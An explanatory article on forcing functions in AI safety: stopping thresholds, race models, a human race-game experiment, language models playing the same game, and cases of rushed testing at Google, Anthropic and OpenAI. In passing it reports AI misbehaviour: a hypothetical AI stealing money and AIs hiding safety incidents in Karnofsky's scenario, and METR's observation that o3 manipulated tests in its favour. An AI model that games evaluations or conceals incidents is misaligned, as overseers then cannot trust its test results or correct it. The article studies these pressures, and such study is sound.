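# Forcing functions in AI safety: how competitive and political pressure can push decision-makers into poor choices at a pivotal moment

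## What a forcing function is, and when it matters

In AI safety, a forcing function is an outside pressure that makes people decide sooner, or differently, than the safety evidence alone would warrant. A small number of people in companies and governments decide whether to train, release or halt work on powerful AI systems, and they rarely have only safety to consider. A rival may be about to launch a similar product, investors may expect revenue by a certain quarter, or a minister may want the country to stay ahead of another. Any of these pressures can shorten testing or lead decision-makers to accept more risk. Because the record of AI companies is only a few years long, research on such pressure also draws on game theory, psychology and the history of technology.

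### Three older meanings of the term

In mathematics, a forcing function is an outside input that drives a system. The equation for a weight on a spring is m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = F(t), where x is the weight's position, m its mass, c the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. F(t) is the forcing function, a push that depends on time and not on the weight's position. Friction alone would bring the weight to rest, but under F(t) the weight ends up moving in step with the push, wherever it started.

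Designers use the term "forcing function" for a constraint that prevents an error. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Donald Norman describes constraints under which failure at one stage blocks the next step, as when a car won't start without its key. An interlock makes people do things in the right order, as when a microwave oven cuts its own power when the door opens. A lock-in keeps an operation going, like the prompt that appears when a user tries to quit without saving. A lockout keeps people away from danger, like the gate that stops people fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement. Norman adds that forcing functions are a nuisance in ordinary use, which leads many people to disable them. Some operators tied down the "dead man's switch" that should stop a machine when its operator collapses.

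In *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (2021), Wan and Bolton complain that even the design literature defines the term loosely. They separate hard forcing functions, which make the wrong action impossible, from soft ones, which work through warnings, training, rules and laws. Some cars have a hard forcing function that stops them from starting until the fuel cap is back in place. Wan and Bolton warn that hard constraints also take away people's freedom to improvise in situations the designer did not foresee.

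In management, a forcing function is an event that compels a decision. The Fivecoat Consulting Group's *Forcing Functions (#28)*, which draws on its author's staff work on cutting US troop numbers in Bosnia and Afghanistan, applies the term to any task or event that makes a company act and produce a result. *The Personal MBA*, a business handbook, recommends artificial time limits on research because people put off difficult choices in the name of collecting more information. That is good advice when a wrong choice is easy to undo, but when the decision is about a dangerous technology, a time limit may stop people from collecting safety evidence.

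The AI safety sense is closest to the mathematical and managerial ones. Like the push on the spring, a rival's launch date comes from outside. It doesn't change because a safety team has found a problem, but it can still force a decision. The design sense is nearly the opposite. *TBM 30/53*, by the product writer cutlefish, quotes a definition in which a forcing function stops people from acting until they have consciously considered the relevant information. A competitive deadline can make that information irrelevant.

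AI safety writers have no standard definition of "forcing function", and one of the clearest uses of the term in the field is favourable. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, lists "an internal forcing function" among the original aims of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company hoped the policy would compel staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. Anthropic says this worked, and that it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in order to comply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now extends the idea to a published list of safety goals, meant to secure resources for work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company is using the list as a forcing function to counter another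 one, competitive pressure. In Wan and Bolton's terms the list is a soft forcing function, since Anthropic calls the goals public targets and not hard commitments.

Writers who worry about harmful pressure more often speak of "competitive pressures" or "race dynamics" than of forcing functions. They mean that each developer moves faster or takes more risk because others might get ahead. Pressure can also push towards caution, as when a legal deadline makes a company finish a risk assessment it would otherwise have postponed. Whether a forcing function does good or harm depends on which decision it affects and what it displaces.

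### Pivotal decisions and who makes them

A pivotal decision is one that could lead to very large harm that is hard to reverse. Once thieves have copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), for example, the developer cannot undo the theft. Most decisions at an AI company are not pivotal and need less attention. If a chatbot gives poor answers after an update, the company can withdraw the update.

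The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of its criteria for tracking a risk most closely is that the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

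A company may face a pivotal decision well before a public launch. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development if a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, such as carrying out AI research entirely by itself, before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy also covers models that only its own staff use, because these models could influence how the company trains and tests later ones.

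At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what it means for development and release. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' systems pose the danger anyway, they need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. At both companies, the people who weigh the safety evidence are also responsible for the company's commercial success, although others can check them.

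In a government, the choice belongs to whoever has the legal power to fund, permit or forbid a system, which may be a head of government, a minister, a legislature or a regulator. The laws that Anthropic cites from California, New York and the European Union require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but leave the initial judgement about a particular release to the company. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes approval regulation, under which a developer would need an official's permission. The official would then make the pivotal decision and face much of the pressure.

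### A simple model of stopping

A little arithmetic shows where pressure enters. The model is an illustration, not a description of how any company calculates. Let r be the estimated chance that going ahead leads to disaster, and C the harm that the disaster would do. Let L be the loss that the decision-maker expects from delay: lost sales, a lost lead over rivals, angry investors or voters, benefits that arrive later. C and L share one unit of measurement. Going ahead then carries an expected harm of r × C, and the decision-maker stops if

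r × C > L, or equivalently r > L / C.

The decision-maker delays or halts when the estimated risk exceeds the stopping threshold, L / C. With C = 100 and L = 5, the threshold is 5%. If a competitor then announces a launch and the perceived loss from delay, L, rises to 30, the threshold rises to 30%, though nothing about the AI system has changed.

| Perceived loss from delay (L), with C = 100 | Stopping threshold | Choice if tests put the risk at 10% | Choice if tests put the risk at 20% |
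|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | stop | stop |
| 15 | 15% | go ahead | stop |
| 30 | 30% | go ahead | go ahead |

Now suppose that the safety tests never return an estimate above 20%. Such a ceiling is realistic. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Because the threshold in the example is 30%, no realistic test result can stop the release, and pressure dominates the decision. In general, this happens once L reaches the highest estimate the tests can return multiplied by C. In the example, that product is 20.

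At L = 15, the pressure changes one outcome in the table, but a bad enough test result would still stop the release. At L = 30, the safety team may work just as carefully and write the same report, but the report does not affect the decision. An outsider who sees only one release cannot tell which case it is. If the tests put the risk at 3%, for example, the developer goes ahead in every row. To know whether the evidence counted, the outsider has to learn which finding, if any, would have changed the decision.

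The model covers a single choice, but risk accumulates over repeated choices. A developer that goes ahead ten times, with an independent 5% risk of disaster each time, faces about a 40% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The model also treats C and L as plain amounts, without accounting for reversibility. A decision-maker can end a delay at any time, but an irreversible disaster removes every later chance to correct the mistake, so C should include that loss.

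### How pressure leads to a poor choice

Pressure can lead to a poor decision through any of the three quantities. First, the decision-maker may leave harm to other people out of C. *Certified Safe* points out that the dangers of general AI are spread across whole populations, so developers do not bear most of the harm from a failure, but they collect most of the rewards of success. If a disaster would do harm of 100 to the world but only 10 to the company, and the company counts only its own harm, an L of 5 gives a threshold of 50% instead of 5%. Competition reinforces this, because a company that counts everyone's losses will hold back when a less scrupulous rival does not. OpenAI and Anthropic both define the harms they want to prevent as harms to society at large, but those definitions do not settle how much weight the harms get against a launch date.

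Decision-makers may also overestimate L. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a debate inside a leading AI company that could soon build a model ten times as large as any before it. One speaker fears a disaster. The other replies that the real disaster would be a competitor reaching the market first, and points to a chart showing that safety incidents are falling. The first speaker objects that researchers could not explain why an AI had stolen money, even after a week of studying it, and that incidents may be falling because the AIs have become better at hiding them. In this debate, the loss from delay is taken for granted, while the speaker who wants to wait has to prove the danger. Suppose the rival is in fact a year behind and the true L is 5, but the company believes it is 30. If the company estimates the risk at 12%, it goes ahead when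 it should stop. Such mistakes are hard to correct in time because rivals keep their progress secret, and in formal models of races, even well-informed developers can end up taking more risk than any of them would like.

The remaining error is to have too little time to measure r. Testers need time for elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, and when they hurry they are more likely to miss an ability than to report one that doesn't exist. For this reason OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality elicitation. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk and found the results ambiguous, partly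 because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If full testing would put r at 12%, a hurried week of testing may put it at 4%, and a decision-maker with a sensible threshold of 5% then goes ahead. As a partial remedy, both companies report that they have treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when they could not rule it out.

More testing helps only with this last error. If a decision-maker's threshold is already higher than any result the tests could return, more testing won't change the decision. Correcting it requires counting the harm more fully or estimating the loss from delay more accurately.

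### When a high loss from delay is a sound reason

Yielding to pressure is not always a mistake, because L can be high for good reasons. Delay may hold back a medicine or a defence against cyberattacks. Delay can also reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved forward without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose that going ahead carries a 10% risk, with an expected harm of 10, and that delay would cost 3 in lost business. The developer should stop. If delay would also let a reckless rival take the lead, adding 12 to the expected harm to the world, L becomes 15, and going ahead is the better choice.

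Everything then depends on the figure of 12. That figure is based on guesses about what competitors will do, test results provide little evidence about it, and the people who estimate it work for a company that benefits from a high estimate. Every developer can make the same argument about the others. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation the argument describes had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. If the company relies on the argument when it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, its policy requires it to publish, with some redactions, what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how that comparison affected its decision.

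## Why competition can make rational developers take more risk

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on what its rivals will do, and their plans depend on what they expect from the developer. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way. In most game-theoretic models of AI development, a close race for a large prize is dangerous. Having more rivals, or better information about them, adds to the danger in some models but not in others. Experiments have tested only a small part of the theory.

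### The prisoner's dilemma and what it leaves out

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it leaves a player better off whatever the other does, but if both defect, both are worse off than if they had cooperated. In the AI version, cooperating means developing carefully and defecting means racing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, and that preventing this may require them to solve collective action problems, in which individually sensible choices lead to a result that everyone dislikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects that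 case. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the gains, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

An example with invented numbers shows when the dilemma applies. Two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, that one wins. If either or both race, a disaster occurs with probability r, destroying the prize and causing each developer a loss of 90.

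| Chance of disaster once anyone races | Own choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | careful | 5 | −1.8 |
| 2% | race | 8 | 3.1 |
| 10% | careful | 5 | −9 |
| 10% | race | 0 | −4.5 |

At a 2% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 5 they get when both are careful to the 3.1 they get when both race. At a 10% risk, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does better to race if its rival races, because the danger exists anyway and racing at least gives a chance of the prize. This is a coordination game, in which either both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. The game changes from one type to the other at a risk of 5%, where the payoff from racing alone, 10(1 − r) − 90r, falls to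 5, the same as when both are careful.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, whereas in a coordination game, a trustworthy assurance that the rival will hold back is enough to make it stop. The size of the risk determines which game the developers are playing, and people disagree widely about how large it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom.

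In the bottom row of the table, two racing developers each expect to lose 4.5, yet neither would gain by stopping alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar "suicide region," in which competition drives firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. A greater catastrophic risk widens this region instead of deterring the race. This can happen because, as in the table, a developer with a racing rival faces the same expected harm from disaster whether it races or not, so that harm doesn't affect its choice.

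A developer whose rival is already racing can leave the risk of disaster out of its decision only if joining the race adds no danger. If two racers make disaster twice as likely as one does, care becomes the dominant strategy once each racer adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk. A developer who argues that the danger will come anyway is therefore making the factual claim that its own work adds very little to it.

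The prisoner's dilemma also happens only once, whereas developers choose their speed month after month and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms making these repeated choices. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of it. Tied firms can both pause while this gap is small, but they race once it is large. In the model, risk levels off as the gap grows, so a firm that is already far ahead of safety research adds little danger by speeding up. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

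### "Racing to the Precipice"

Developers also differ in skill and choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

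A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going just below s − Δ. A win at that level is worth s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower stays back as long as

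s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety level, s, to Δ / e (its lead divided by the enmity), or to complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4 and cuts the risk to 60%. The leader wins in both cases and the follower never builds anything, but the threat that the follower might do so makes the leader less careful.

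Teams may also not know anyone's capability, not even their own. A small cut ε in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the top of the range from which each team's capability is randomly drawn. When µ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on precautions gains little. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × s × e / µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because with n equal teams the lower safety matters only in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ / (e × n). Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

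The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster at an enmity of 1:

| Range of capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Information about rivals adds to the risk here because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind knows it must cut precautions to stay ahead. Under public information, more teams increase the risk by shrinking the expected lead, which is µ / (n + 1) for n teams.

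Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

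*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, public information is less risky than private information unless a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The two models include both effects but differ on which usually prevails, so neither is a good basis for a general rule that secrecy makes races safer.

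### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

The economist Mattias Polborn has reached opposite results in two papers on how the number of competitors affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size, but they race even when it is larger and they expect to lose. In an announcement of the paper by the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate".

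Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses once the number of competitors passes the critical size. With few competitors, UChicago Harris reports, better-supplied firms may become safer because they have enough to do safety work alongside development.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that competition is most dangerous with two rivals and that adding more reduces recklessness. In its model, each player decides how few restrictions to place on a technology, and a catastrophe follows if the least restricted version passes an unknown limit. The most reckless player therefore sets the risk for everyone. When all players are level, a small step towards recklessness raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 1/4 for two players, 2/9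 for three and 3/16 for four. With many players, a small step rarely changes who wins, but the player who takes it still faces the full catastrophe. Two is the worst number as long as the most reckless player values victory less than it fears the catastrophe.

Polborn also shows that if a technological edge is decisive enough, players drop all restrictions even when they value winning very little compared with survival. Total recklessness is always one possible equilibrium, because if only one player becomes more careful, that player falls behind and no one is safer.

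Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how danger adds up across firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers two cases. If each of N labs contributes 1/N of the industry's danger, then as more labs join, each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates, and all of them race harder. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, because more labs could cause a disaster.

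Gan also measures how much competition changes labs' willingness to wait. Under a rule that binds all labs, they accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab in a three-way race accepts the same delay only if it lowers the hazard by 8.3 points. Of those points, 0.25 come from the ordinary preference for earlier income, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The risk of catastrophe is 53% in a race between two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four.

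These percentages describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. When Gan lowers the starting risk to 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap between racing and a common rule instead of 65%, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The model supports the claim that a contest can make waiting much harder to justify, but it does not show how hard waiting is to justify at any real company.

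### A race game in which safety rules can help or harm

In the models so far, players work out their best choice. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy instead spreads because people copy others who earn more. Han, Moniz Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts applied this approach to AI in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), and argued that regulation helps only under certain combinations of risk and time-scale. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han turned a version of the model into a game that people can play.

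Two players act as rival companies. In each round, both choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Each player earns 1 unit if both choose safe and 2 if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

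Choosing unsafe raises a player's risk of losing everything in a later setback. Only players who win or tie face this risk, which equals a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

The best choice over a whole game depends on the maximum risk. For players who always choose the same option, the average earnings are:

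| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Where play settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 115.5 | 5.4 | 64.6 | both unsafe |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | both unsafe |
| 70% | 59 | 36.5 | 5.4 | 20.4 | either both safe or both unsafe |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 | both safe |

A rule that forced both companies to be safe would cost them money at a 5% risk, since they earn more when both are unsafe. At 30% the rule would help, because both would rather be safe but either would earn less by being safe alone. At 70% each may need only assurance that the other will be safe, and at 95% the rule would be unnecessary. The boundaries between these four cases are at about 13%, 51% and 92%. They are based only on the two companies' earnings. If a setback also harmed outsiders, a rule would become worthwhile at a lower risk.

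The evolutionary model adds two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one opening with safe and the other with unsafe. Simulated players with earnings f_B switch to the strategy of a player with earnings f_A with probability 1 / (1 + exp[−β(f_A − f_B)]), where β measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. Players also occasionally switch at random. When the two copying strategies are available, the strategy of always playing safe dies out at all three risk levels the researchers tested. A rival who opens with one unsafe move and then plays safe stays half a step ahead and wins with hardly any risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, the strategy that opens safe and then copies takes over.

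### What people did in the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants received £2 plus a bonus, and 100 units in the game were worth £2. They could see both companies' progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

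The model and the participants differed sharply. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model's predictions for a population in which earnings guide imitation strongly:

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Predicted share of unsafe choices | Observed share, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 2% | 56% |

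The model predicted that unsafe play would collapse between 60% and 90%, but it did not. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by assuming weak imitation and more random switching. With so much noise in the model, a match to moderate rates of unsafe play supports the model only modestly.

The data did not support the study's main preregistered hypotheses. Participants did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%; the standardised difference was −0.03 (Cohen's d, where 0.2 counts as small). Their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand by a choice among six coin-flip bets, also did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

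Unsafe play was more common in the 10% condition, which the researchers added later, than in the 60% condition (d = 0.34) or the 90% condition (d = 0.32). But 69% of participants in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other personal characteristics.

The result in the paper's title comes from further analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice next were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

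The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left first-round behaviour out of the analysis (p = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead instead went with slightly more unsafe play. Averaged over all situations, position had no statistically significant effect.

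The rules of the game also give trailing players a reason to gamble, because someone who finishes behind cannot suffer a setback and so risks little by choosing the unsafe option. The researchers describe the pattern as fear of falling behind, but players who were simply calculating their chances would behave the same way. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. It gives fairly good evidence that people in a race respond to each other's carelessness, but only tentative evidence that those who fall behind become more reckless.

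### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game and compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it least often (17%), followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

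Similar averages hid different behaviour. The researchers found 11 typical patterns, which covered about 87% of the records. All 11 occurred among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into just three. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the people, but 52% of its records fitted none of the patterns. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the two players was a far better predictor.

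The researchers also told some models that they represented an executive with a given appetite for risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured risk appetite had almost no relationship with unsafe play. A company that asked a language model for advice on a race could therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk in its own prompt.

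Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. They tested no other model this way, so the result shows little about larger ones, but it does show that plausible moves are poor evidence that a model is playing strategically. In further games with three to five players, two OpenAI models did not become steadily more or less unsafe as the number of players grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these games cannot settle the dispute about the number of rivals.

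### When carelessness is costly for the careless firm

In most of these models, a disaster hurts everyone equally. Many real accidents mainly hurt the company that causes them, which weakens the incentive to race. In the earlier example, racing carries a 2% chance of shared disaster. Suppose it also carries an expected loss of k from ordinary accidents that hurt only the racer. Against a careful rival, racing is no longer the better choice once k exceeds 3, the difference between 8 and 5. Against a racing rival, the threshold is 4.9, the difference between 3.1 and −1.8. A 10% chance of an accident with a loss of 50 gives k = 5, which would make care the dominant strategy.

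The same change can be made to the model in "Racing to the Precipice". Suppose that a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and that the other team is no worse off than if its rival had succeeded. The follower gets 1 − e whenever it lets the leader win, whatever the leader's safety level s, so it stays back as long as s − Δ ≤ 1 − e. With a lead Δ of 0.2 and an enmity e of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4 without being challenged. At an enmity of 1, the change makes no difference, because the follower would still rather risk ruin than lose.

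Customers can have a similar effect. If they pay a careful developer a bonus, the bonus changes the comparison in the example exactly as k does, and a bonus worth more than 4.9 makes care the dominant strategy. But customers can only reward safety they can observe and care about. A business will notice if an AI system leaks its files, but will find it much harder to judge whether the same system could help a stranger make a weapon. Most of the harm from such a weapon would also fall on other people.

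Liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, can make a developer take harm to others into account. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, private liability raises the cost of unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize among firms weakens the incentive to deploy first. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth 50 causes a disaster that costs 1,000, the courts can recover at most 50, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no courts to enforce payment. Liability is therefore likely to work best on moderate accidents. It reduces the risk of catastrophe mainly to the extent that precautions against moderate accidents also prevent catastrophes.

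The experiment with people gives some reason for caution about all these remedies, since unsafe play did not fall when the maximum private risk rose from 60% to 90%. But the participants were playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, and their companies had no customers, employees, regulators or reputation. They could see their rival's progress exactly but could not talk to the rival or sign an agreement, and their choices put nobody else in danger. Real companies also make decisions through executives, engineers, lawyers and investors who may want different things. Games like this can show that a set of incentives is enough to make ordinary people take risks, but only the companies' own record can show how often such incentives determine a real launch decision.

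## How commercial pressure has affected real decisions

Outsiders learn about launch decisions mostly from the companies themselves or from anonymous employees, and these accounts explain what executives decided more often than why. A company that releases a model a week after its rival may be responding to the rival or following a plan it made months earlier. Better evidence of pressure comes from a decision-maker who names competition as a reason, or from a colleague who saw the decision being made. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, safety concerns changed a schedule, usually by days or weeks, but no company in these cases abandoned a model it had meant to sell.

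### Claude and Bard, 2022–2023

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he called the decision "very commercially expensive" but argued that it had gained time. It gained only a few months, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Anthropic launched Claude the following March.

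Google had also kept its chatbots away from the public. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red". The company announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023 and opened it to users in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard had urged Google not to launch it, and that a manager responsible for reviewing AI risks had overruled her team's finding that it was not ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had approved a limited experiment with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Competition very probably caused the hurry, since Google changed its plans after a rival's launch. The reviewers' finding seems to have affected how Google launched Bard more than whether it did. But the decision was hardly pivotal, since Google could withdraw Bard.

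### The safety test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when senior members of its safety team told Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek report that May, competitors were rushing to release their own models at the time, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

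Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They set up in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to go without sleep and finish the tests in 72 hours so the company could keep to its release date. Amodei recalls answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." He told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

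If the test had shown that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge build such a weapon, Anthropic's policy at the time would have required stronger safeguards. Until those were ready, the company would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or withhold it. Safety evidence could therefore have changed this decision, and a suspicion alone was enough to delay the release. But the test came out well, so nobody learned whether Anthropic would have accepted a delay of several months. Amodei called even the short delay "painful", and he told Bloomberg Businessweek that "you can't really fight the market head-on". The story, which reflects well on Amodei, relies heavily on his own recollection.

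The safety staff proposed the rushed test themselves, without being asked by any executive, so the launch date had influenced even the people whose job was to question it.

### Shorter testing and late safety documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests, citing eight people who worked at the company or tested its models from outside. According to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), they said they now had days for work that would once have taken several months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and had found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, a much more capable model due out that April.

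The sources blamed competition, especially from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek that let anyone download their models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also lists Meta, Google and xAI among the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster.

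Testers are good sources on how much time they had, but they know less about why the leadership chose a shorter schedule, unless they were present for the decision. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, confirmed part of the story under its own name. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time to test o3 than an earlier model, o1, and expected that o3 would have performed better with more testing effort. Even so, METR noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

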